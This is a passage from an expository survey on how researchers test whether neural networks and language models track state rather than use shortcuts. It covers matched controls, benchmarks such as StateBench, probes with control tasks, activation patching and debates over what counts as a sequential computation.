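A designer can also leave most of the data alone and add matched pairs. At position 8 of the strip, the previous total is 7, the input is 5 and the answer is 2. Its twin has the input 0, so the answer is 7. Shifted copy gives 7 for both, while a model that adds gets both right. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, shifted copy scores zero. A model that copies when the input is 0 and otherwise guesses a digit other than the previous total would get one pair in nine. Using pairs with two different nonzero inputs would lower this to one in 81.

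Dong used items of this kind to find out which rule a model had learned. In the task with the two-term recurrence, some symbols are the sum of the *K* symbols before them, modulo 64. When two such sums are next to each other, subtracting one equation from the other gives

*s*ₜ = 2*s*ₜ₋₁ − *s*ₜ₋ₖ₋₁ (with *k* = *K*)

so two earlier symbols are enough, however large *K* is. Dong scored the positions where the symbol just before is not a sum. There the recurrence gives a wrong answer, while adding the *K* symbols still works. For *K* = 2, accuracy at these positions was 94% of the accuracy where both rules work, so the models were adding. For *K* = 3 it was 11%, and for *K* = 4 it was 3%, which is an absolute accuracy of 1.5%, about chance.

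Training times supported this. If all models from *K* = 3 upwards use the same two symbols, a larger *K* should not slow training. Training took 1,738 steps at *K* = 3 and 962 at *K* = 6. Dong's extrapolation from models that add had suggested about 300,000 steps at *K* = 6.

Matched items separate only the rules that the designer had in mind. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, went further by choosing a case that a whole family of rules must get wrong. The paper uses a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of ones among itself and its two neighbours. The training loss leaves out the outcome of one of the eight possible patterns wherever it occurs. Changing any single cell reverses the outcome, so the patterns most like the hidden one all have the opposite outcome. Gray proves that several standard methods that predict from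 similar cases, including nearest neighbours, must get the hidden case wrong.

A model can still work out the hidden outcome because Gray trains it to predict several steps in a row, and a wrong value for the hidden pattern causes errors in later, visible cells. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) with the same information got every visible case right and under 0.5% of the hidden ones. Of 80 small transformers trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), eight recovered the hidden outcome. Success here rules out prediction by similarity in the raw input, but showing what the model does instead requires evidence from inside it, which the next section covers.

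### One source, four levels of difficulty

StateBench, a benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), tests language models on matched problems. Each problem assigns starting values to between 2 and 16 variables and updates them up to 64,000 times, and the model must give the final values. The generator first writes a problem in which variables swap values or receive new constants, then rewrites the updates to make three easier versions.

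Suppose *a* is 4, *b* is 9 and the next update copies *b* into *a*. The four versions of that update are:

| Level | Update | What a model needs to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | *a* ← *b* | Know what *b* holds at that moment |
| Soluble | *a* ← *a* + 5 | Add to the old value |
| Aperiodic | *a* ← 9 | Find the last value given for *a* |
| R-trivial | *a* ← 4 | Repeat the starting value |

All four levels have the same number of variables and distinct values, with updates in the same places, so a gap in accuracy between levels is unlikely to come from the amount of material to read. Copying the initial state always gives the right answer at the r-trivial level, and copying the latest stated value always gives it at the aperiodic level. Only the two harder levels require more than finding the right value and repeating it.

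The benchmark also measures how many steps matter, by counting the points at which changing a variable could alter the final answer. The median share of such points is 8% at the two easier levels and about 75% at the two harder ones.

Four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the two levels that need only copying. On the harder levels, their accuracy fell with length and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is good evidence that they can find a value in a very long text more reliably than keep one up to date. It doesn't show that they were copying on the shorter problems, where they did better.

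Wording also made a large difference. StateBench presents each problem in six formats, including code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms. At the r-trivial level, which needs only copying, small pretrained models were almost perfect in one format and near chance when the same problems appeared as spreadsheet instructions. A low score on a harder level could therefore also come from the wording, and without the r-trivial level, a researcher could mistake that score for a failure of state tracking.

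### How long a bit has to last

Liu and colleagues made their write-and-read task harder or easier by varying how often the stored bit can change. Besides the training strings (80% "ignore") and the sparse strings (98%) described earlier, they used dense strings (10%). On average, the last write is about 10 instructions back in the training strings, two in the dense strings and dozens in the sparse ones.

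This changes the memory required, but it doesn't affect every shortcut. Repeating the last bit read remains about 75% accurate in all three settings. Another rule is to repeat the latest bit of any kind, including bits the model should ignore. This rule is always right after a write or a read, and right half the time after an "ignore".

| Share of "ignore" | Repeat the last bit read | Repeat the latest bit |
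| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 98% | 75% | 51% |

A score of 95% on the dense strings would therefore be no evidence of memory. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring 100% accuracy and testing on both kinds of string.

Scoring also covers only the bits that follow a read instruction. About nine in ten bits in the training strings are random. If every bit were scored, a perfect model would get about 55% accuracy, and a model that repeats the last bit read would get 52.5%.

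Transformers made occasional errors on both sparse and dense strings, and the error rate varied widely between training runs. Together, the two test sets ruled out the possibility, considered by Liu and colleagues, that the models were looking only at a short window of recent symbols. The sparse strings alone might have suggested this shortcut, but a model using it would do little better than guessing on most of them, and the transformers were mostly right. The shortcut also would not explain the errors on dense strings.

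Later designs have done better. *TRA* (2025) reports a transformer that fully solves the benchmark and tentatively describes it as the first to do so. In *First Passage Attention* (2026), four of six attention designs had an error of at most 1% in all 15 training runs, and the other two exceeded 1% in every run.

### Invalid strings that look valid

In another type of test, a model decides whether a string follows a rule, and its score depends heavily on how the designer chooses the strings that break the rule. For example, the rule might require some bits, a # and the same bits again, as in 001#001. Only about three in 100 million random strings of 41 symbols have their only # in the middle. If all the invalid strings were random, a model could therefore score almost 100% by checking for a single # in the middle, without comparing the two halves.

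Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, generate invalid strings in two ways. Half the time they draw a random string. Otherwise, they insert, delete or replace a few symbols in a valid string, then check that the result is invalid. For example, changing one bit of 001#001 to give 001#011 leaves the format intact, so only a comparison of the halves can detect the error.

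One of their 18 tasks amounts to keeping a running total. Each string lists instructions to move left, move right or stay on a circle of five positions, then ends with a digit. The string is valid if the digit matches the final position. The best transformer, simple recurrent network and LSTM each scored 93%, and all three had trouble with strings that had the right format but the wrong digit.

A rule that checks only the format would make exactly these mistakes, and it would score 93% if about one test string in 14 were of this kind. A score of 93% is therefore weak evidence that the networks counted, though it doesn't prove that they used such a rule. If all the invalid test strings had been random, almost none of these mistakes would have shown up in the score.

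The edited strings were harder in other tasks too. In two languages that Butoi and colleagues examined closely, the transformer struggled most with strings one or two edits away from a valid one. A benchmark that reports accuracy by number of edits would show this pattern directly.

### A pair of operations barred from training

*A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (Lee, 2026) tests whether a model has memorised the effects of neighbouring operations. The state combines the symmetries of two triangles, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 possibilities. Operations A and B act on the first triangle, and C and D act on the second. No training sequence contains A followed directly by C, or C followed directly by A, but every test sequence contains both pairs.

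Lee's own model was trained on sequences of eight operations and tested on sequences of up to 1,048,576. It got the final state right in all 250 test sequences at every length. Its final step rounds its internal state to the nearest of the 36 allowed states. Lee gave three comparison models a similar final step, and at the greatest length they got between two and six of 250 right, compared with about seven expected from guessing.

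The barred pairs are a less demanding test than they sound, because A and C act on different triangles and so have the same effect in either order. Lee acknowledges this and repeated the test with A and B, whose order does matter, and then with C and D. The results were almost the same. At the greatest length, Lee's model scored 250 out of 250 and the others scored at most eight.

Even in the repeat, the training data can include the effect of A followed by B. The sequence A, C, B is allowed, and C does not change the first triangle, so that triangle undergoes A and then B. The test therefore excludes memorised pairs of neighbouring symbols, but a model may already have been trained on their combined effect. Lee says that the test rules out only one direct route to memorisation.

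The comparison models' failures are harder to interpret. The models trained on 200 sequences, fewer than six for each possible final state, for five epochs in batches of 40, which gives only 25 parameter updates. The shortest test was also 512 times as long as the training sequences, so length alone could explain the failures.

To show that the comparison models worked, Lee tried them on an easier task in which order doesn't matter, this time with 1,000 training sequences and eight epochs. Two of them scored 100% and the third 81%. But on a six-state task in which order does matter, they scored 16% to 19%, about what guessing would score. They may never have learned to track an order-dependent state, in which case barring a pair from training made no difference. One of the three averages its inputs without regard to order, so it could not have learned this. Training the same models with all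 pairs allowed, and testing them at the training length, would show whether the barred pairs caused any of the failures.

Lee's model was also trained directly on what each operation does and how many times it must be repeated to return to the start, whereas the comparison models learned only from the final state. Lee mentions a pending patent application and has not disclosed the form of the model's internal state or released its training code, so other researchers can reproduce the test data but not the winning result.

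A further experiment shows how much this help could matter. The state is one of the 120 arrangements of five items, and there are only two operations. Lee bars both mixed pairs from training, so every training sequence repeats a single operation. Such sequences of a given length can end in at most two of the 120 states. No model could learn the task from those examples alone, so Lee's model, which made no errors, must have relied on the extra training information and on a design that combines operations correctly from the outset. That is a legitimate way to build a state tracker, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether the other models would have memorised pairs.

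### When training explains a failure

A model can fail a harder test because its training didn't prepare it, even if it could have learned the computation. Liu and colleagues trained the same transformer that had made errors on sparse and dense strings, this time on a mixture of strings with 10%, 90% and 98% "ignore" instructions. The errors almost disappeared, and six of 25 runs had none. The original failures were therefore evidence about what the model learned from the 80% strings, not about what a transformer can represent.

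Longer training can have a similar effect. Gray reran the hidden-pattern test on the patterns that had failed at first, this time training for 220 epochs, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The amount of data matters too. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn to track state fairly efficiently at one fixed length, but need much more data to handle several lengths.

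Strict controls can make the problem worse. In the strictest version of the running total, a model that correctly adds 15 of 16 inputs is still at chance, so training doesn't reward a nearly correct method. A designer can keep the test strict but include easier cases in training, as in the triangle task. Training can either use sequences of every length from one upwards or score every position.

The best answer to the objection is to include an easy matched task and a solver known to succeed. For the running total, the easy task could use the same input strings but ask for the last nonzero input. A model that fails this task has trouble with the format, the length or the training, so its failure on the total is not specific evidence about its ability to add. StateBench's r-trivial level is the same kind of control for language models.

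An exact solver shows that the available information determines the answer. Gray used an equation solver to confirm that two steps of the automaton are enough to identify the hidden outcome and that one step is not. A trained solver also shows that some model can learn the task from the examples. In the write-and-read task, the LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, with one twentieth of the transformers' training data and training steps. The strings therefore contain enough information, so the transformers' errors must come from something about the transformers or how they learn.

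StateBench has a trained solver for most of its levels. The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on problems with up to 256 updates. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, learned all four levels at those lengths and still worked on much longer problems at the three easier levels. Transformers did not fully learn the general level even at the training lengths. Sorting the general problems from easy to hard during training slightly improved one of the two transformer versions and had almost no effect on the other. More training might still help, so the comparison only supports a conclusion about these transformers with this amount of training.

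The solver has to succeed on the same task, with the same kind of answer. Earlier work found that recurrent networks could track moves around a circle perfectly when they had to output the final position. In the version by Butoi and colleagues, the networks had to judge whether a given position was correct, and their accuracy stayed at 93%. Larger models, more training data and more of the difficult invalid strings did not help.

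## Does a model that passes the controls carry out the computation?

In the strictest version of the running total from the previous section, a model that gets every test sequence right must use all the inputs, but it could combine them in several ways. For the inputs 7, 5, 9 and 4, it could compute the totals 7, 2, 1 and 5 in order, as the task's formula does. It could add 7 and 5 to get 2, add 9 and 4 to get 3, and then add the 2 and the 3. Or it could find the ordinary sum, 25, and keep only the last digit.

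A researcher might make any of three claims about such a model:

- It beats the known shortcuts.
- It gives the right answer on all inputs of a stated kind, such as every string of up to 16 digits.
- It goes through the intended steps, which here means keeping a running total.

Baselines and controls can show that a model beats the known shortcuts, but not that it is right on all inputs. It may follow a rule that nobody thought of, or fail on rare cases. There are 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits, too many to test, and a model with an error rate of 1.2% still has a 5% chance of getting 250 random strings right in a row. Even a proof that the model is always right would not show that it keeps a running total, because the three methods above give the same answer on every string.

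### Exact methods with few layers

An automaton has a finite number of states, and its current state and the next input symbol determine its next state. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the symbols in a long sequence, so it can't use a separate layer to update the state after each symbol. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes what it can do instead. Liu and colleagues call a network a "shortcut" if it gives the right state at every position of every sequence, with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the sequence's length. A shortcut in this sense makes no errors, so "shallow method" is a safer name for it here.

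A shallow method provably exists for every automaton. Instead of following the state, the network combines the effects of neighbouring updates, first in pairs, then in fours, then in eights. This works even when the order of the updates matters, because the way they are grouped doesn't change the result. Each layer doubles the number of symbols covered, so a sequence of 100 symbols needs about seven layers.

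"Solvable" automata, which break down into counters and resettable memory cells, need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input. They include the running total and the orderings of three or four objects. A running parity needs only one layer, where attention adds up the ones and the rest of the layer works out whether the count is odd.

The orderings of five objects form a group that is not solvable. A transformer of fixed depth (and reasonable width and precision) could track them over sequences of every length only if the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, which most researchers doubt. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still treats the claim that the classes differ as an open conjecture, and adds that a limit on arbitrarily long inputs doesn't explain the errors a model makes on a finite test.

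Training can find shallow methods. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the orderings of five objects, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Many other runs did worse, and in the Tasklets comparison standard transformers scored near zero on the running total. A given model therefore may not learn a shallow method even when one exists.

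The learned methods failed on other kinds of input. A model that counts the ones and then decides whether the count is odd has to learn the answer for each count. Random strings of 100 bits nearly always contain between 35 and 65 ones, and only about one in 1.8 billion contains 80 or more. Accuracy on parity fell as the share of ones moved away from a half, and fell sharply on longer strings. An LSTM made no errors in either test, and neither did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state and to favour recent symbols.

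Liu and colleagues regard exact shallow methods as "perfectly valid". They attribute the failures to partly learned methods, which depend on quantities, such as the count, that the training data may not cover. Such a method then behaves like a shortcut in the ordinary sense, giving right answers on familiar inputs and wrong answers on others.

### What a probe can show

To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to look inside it. The usual first tool is a probe, a simple classifier like the one Li, Nye and Andreas used on the beakers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits, one of which is that the probe may perform the computation itself. If a model only stores the digits it has read, a powerful enough probe could add them up and output the right total, even though the model never calculated it.

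*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its probes identified parts of speech from a language model's representations of words. In the control task, each word received a random label that it kept in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, called *selectivity*, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, so the second probe's high score is much weaker evidence about the language model.

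Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that a representation can't already contain the information needed for random labels. A prompt-based probe in that paper scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task without using information in the representation.

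A control for a sequence task must also account for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls removes that advantage by shuffling the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

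Probes also need a copying baseline. On the quiet running total under teacher forcing, a probe that only extracts the previous target will match the current total 80% of the time. Scoring the probe only at update positions avoids this problem.

### Changing the internal state

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, a researcher performs an *intervention*, which means changing the internal state and observing the output. *Activation patching* is an intervention that replaces part of the state with the corresponding part from another run.

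On the strip from the first section, the total is 7 at position 7, the next input is 5 and the next total is 2. Suppose a model sees only the inputs, and a researcher replaces its internal state at position 7 with one from a sequence where the total was 3. If the model updates a stored total, it should answer 8 at position 8 and at the next two positions, where the inputs are 0. A model that adds up the inputs from the start at each position would still answer 2.

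### How language models compose rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used probes and patching to identify the method that transformers learn for tracking the order of three or five objects. The models received up to 100 rearrangements and predicted the resulting order after each one. Before running the experiments, the researchers worked out what each of four possible methods would look like inside the model.

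| Method | How it works | Expected result for a probe of the current order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | Applies one rearrangement per layer | Each layer adds the same number of solved positions |
| Parallel (three objects only) | Finds the whole result in a fixed number of layers | All positions solved at a fixed depth |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring groups, doubling their length | Solved positions double with each layer |
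| Parity-associative | First finds whether the order is odd or even, then the rest by combining groups | As above, but odd or even is clear at every position early on |

An order is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce, and odd otherwise. A model can calculate whether an order is even or odd much more easily than the order itself, because it only has to count the odd rearrangements.

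For patching, Li, Guo and Andreas used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement. Since every rearrangement is reversible, the final orders must also differ. They ran the model on one sequence, replaced the internal states of its first positions at one layer with those from the other sequence, and checked whether the answer changed to the other sequence's answer. If the model uses the associative method, the number of positions they have to replace to change the answer doubles with each layer.

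In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, some trained models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative one. The paper reports no evidence of the sequential method or the fully parallel one. Probes and patching always agreed on which of the two patterns a model had. Only the parity-associative models had attention heads that focused on odd permutations.

Two models could learn different methods even if their training differed only in the order of the data. Both the associative and the parity-associative models were accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. In the parity-associative models, the odd-or-even part of the answer stayed correct for longer than the full answer. The associative models tended to work on longer sequences, a difference that a test at the training length would not reveal.

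Earlier training influenced which method a model learned. Pythia models mostly learned the associative method if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative method if they had not. First training a model to predict parity (odd or even) could switch it to the parity-associative method.

Li, Guo and Andreas describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence. A model without the sequential pattern isn't using the sequential method as they define it, but a model with the associative pattern might be doing something else that looks similar. Ruling out the sequential method is therefore the firmer result, and it applies to models that are almost perfect on the task.

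### Partial tracking

A model may also learn only whether an ordering is odd or even. Three objects have six orderings, of which ABC, BCA and CAB are even and BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. As with the triangle symmetries, a model that identifies the right group of three and guesses within it scores 33%, compared with 17% for guessing among all six.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, show that the same reasoning predicts the accuracy of transformers on many such tasks. If the states divide into blocks of *f* states each, and the model guesses evenly within the block it picks, then

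accuracy ≈ (share of answers in the right block)/*f*

This formula has no parameters to fit to the results. The table compares 1/*f* with the measured accuracy on answers in the right block, for positions 17 to 100.

| States | Number | Block size | Chance | Predicted | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders of three objects | 6 | 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even orders of four objects | 12 | 4 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
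| All orders of four objects | 24 | 12 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| All orders of five objects | 120 | 60 | 0.8% | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

One model trained on the even orders of four objects picked the right block 99.96% of the time and the right order 24.98% of the time. It assigned almost equal probabilities to the orders within the block, and probes could not recover the position within the block from its internal states. The same design learned to count modulo 8 with 99.26% accuracy. In that task every block contains a single state, so identifying the block solves the task.

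The blocks in the table are what remains when a model ignores the order of its inputs. Zhang and Li prove that if all rearrangements are equally likely, the best accuracy for any order-ignoring rule approaches 1/*f* as sequences grow. Their bound on the excess after *t* inputs is

(1 − 1/*f*) √((*t* + 3)/2^(*t*+1))

For three objects and 17 inputs, this is 0.6 percentage points. Shuffling the earlier inputs also barely changed the models' predictions, except near the start of a sequence, where the models tracked the exact order. Longer training didn't remove the plateau. After five million updates on the orders of four objects, one model was reliable for only nine positions, and beyond position 16 it was still guessing among the 12 orders in a block.

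It is unclear why training stalls there. Zhang and Li found that the corrections that would separate the members of a block differ in direction from sequence to sequence and nearly cancel when averaged. But their attempts to alter these corrections did not get a model past the plateau.

On three objects, copying the previous order would score only 17% when all rearrangements are equally likely, so the order-ignoring baseline explains the models' 33%. These transformers had four layers and about 3 million parameters, while Li, Guo and Andreas used Pythia with 160 million parameters in their main experiments, so the two results don't contradict each other.

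Recurrent networks showed a different kind of partial tracking. On the even orders of five objects, a network that ignores the order of its inputs cannot rule out any of the 60 states. During training, all six successful networks went through a stage of tracking the locations of two of the five objects. This leaves three possible orders, and accuracy was near a third. Zhang and Li then copied a few components of the internal state from one sequence to another, using three components in four of the networks and seven in the other two. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions matched the donor sequence's two locations, correctly updated for the new inputs.

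At that stage, the networks were updating a stored state step by step but still got two-thirds of their answers wrong. The associative transformers got nearly every answer right without updating a state this way. High accuracy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for stepwise computation.

### Removing an object from every box

The same tools uncovered a fault in language models that read ordinary sentences, one that the original test could not reveal. Tang and colleagues examined the box task in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used one set of probes on the internal state just before the answer to look for which box each object was in. They used another set to look only for the contents of the box in the question.

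In CodeLlama, the accuracy of linear probes stayed below 0.3 for all the boxes, where chance was about 0.12, but reached about 0.9 for the queried box, where chance was about 0.5. The corresponding skill scores against chance are at most 0.20 and about 0.8. The low score doesn't prove that the model has no record of the other boxes, because linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The probes also found no sign that the model computed the queried box's earlier states in successive layers.

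Tang and colleagues then looked at how the model handles removal. When the text includes an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2, the model marks the jar, which makes "jar" a less likely answer later. A probe could detect the removal at the word "jar" and, even more accurately, at the box number. Erasing the signal at "jar" brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on whether the model left the jar out, so the model did not use the signal there.

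The relevant mark is on the object, so it suppresses the object in every box. This gives the right answer in the original dataset because there is only one of each object. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would give the wrong answer, and wrote 300 items for each. The table shows how often the answer wrongly omitted the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
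| --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The case with two pills is the least ambiguous test, since a reader could take the mistaken instruction about the hat to mean that the hat is gone. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 73% of CodeLlama's failures with the pills and 66% with the hat, but in only 24% with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of two instructions right. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed with the peach, so it can't be relying on a global mark alone.

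These models might well pass controls that test for copying of the opening description, but their removal rule still depended on a regularity that the benchmark's designers had not varied.

### Does a non-sequential method count?

Researchers disagree about what to call a method that skips the intended steps but gives the right answers. On one view, it is as much a computation as the sequential method. For example, processors often work out the carries of an addition in parallel, and this still counts as addition.

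*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a definition that fits this view. A system implements an algorithm if there is a translation between the two such that changing the system and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running it. By this definition, an associative transformer could implement an algorithm, although a different one from the running update.

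The definition depends on which translations are allowed. Without restrictions, a translation could itself add up the stored digits, just as an overly powerful probe can. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four binary inputs. One circuit checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, then compares the results. Another calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, yet a one-to-one relabelling of its variables turns it into the first. If every such relabelling is allowed, intermediate steps will be found in systems that don't keep them separately.

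On the other view, a model tracks state only if it keeps a running record of that state. Tang and colleagues call the box task fundamentally sequential and note that a model with a cumulative record would have the contents of any box available at once. Non-sequential methods have also tended to fail as sequences get longer. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), two- and six-layer transformers tracked five objects without error on at most 14.4% of strings of length 40, a length within the training range. On smaller sets of states, transformers were exact on at most 0.3% of strings longer than those in training, while an LSTM stayed exact.

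But having enough steps doesn't guarantee accuracy. A transformer in the same experiment that applied its layers once per symbol had enough depth to make every update, but it was still not exact. The LSTM's accuracy on five objects also fell as the sequences got longer.

Both sides can accept that the evidence on length counts against the methods these models learned. They would still disagree about an associative method that worked at every tested length. Such a method should pass a benchmark meant to measure whether a model gets the right state, but its success should not count as evidence that the intermediate states exist inside the model. Someone who wanted to monitor CodeLlama by reading the contents of all seven boxes from its internal state would need those states, and the linear probes mostly failed to find them.
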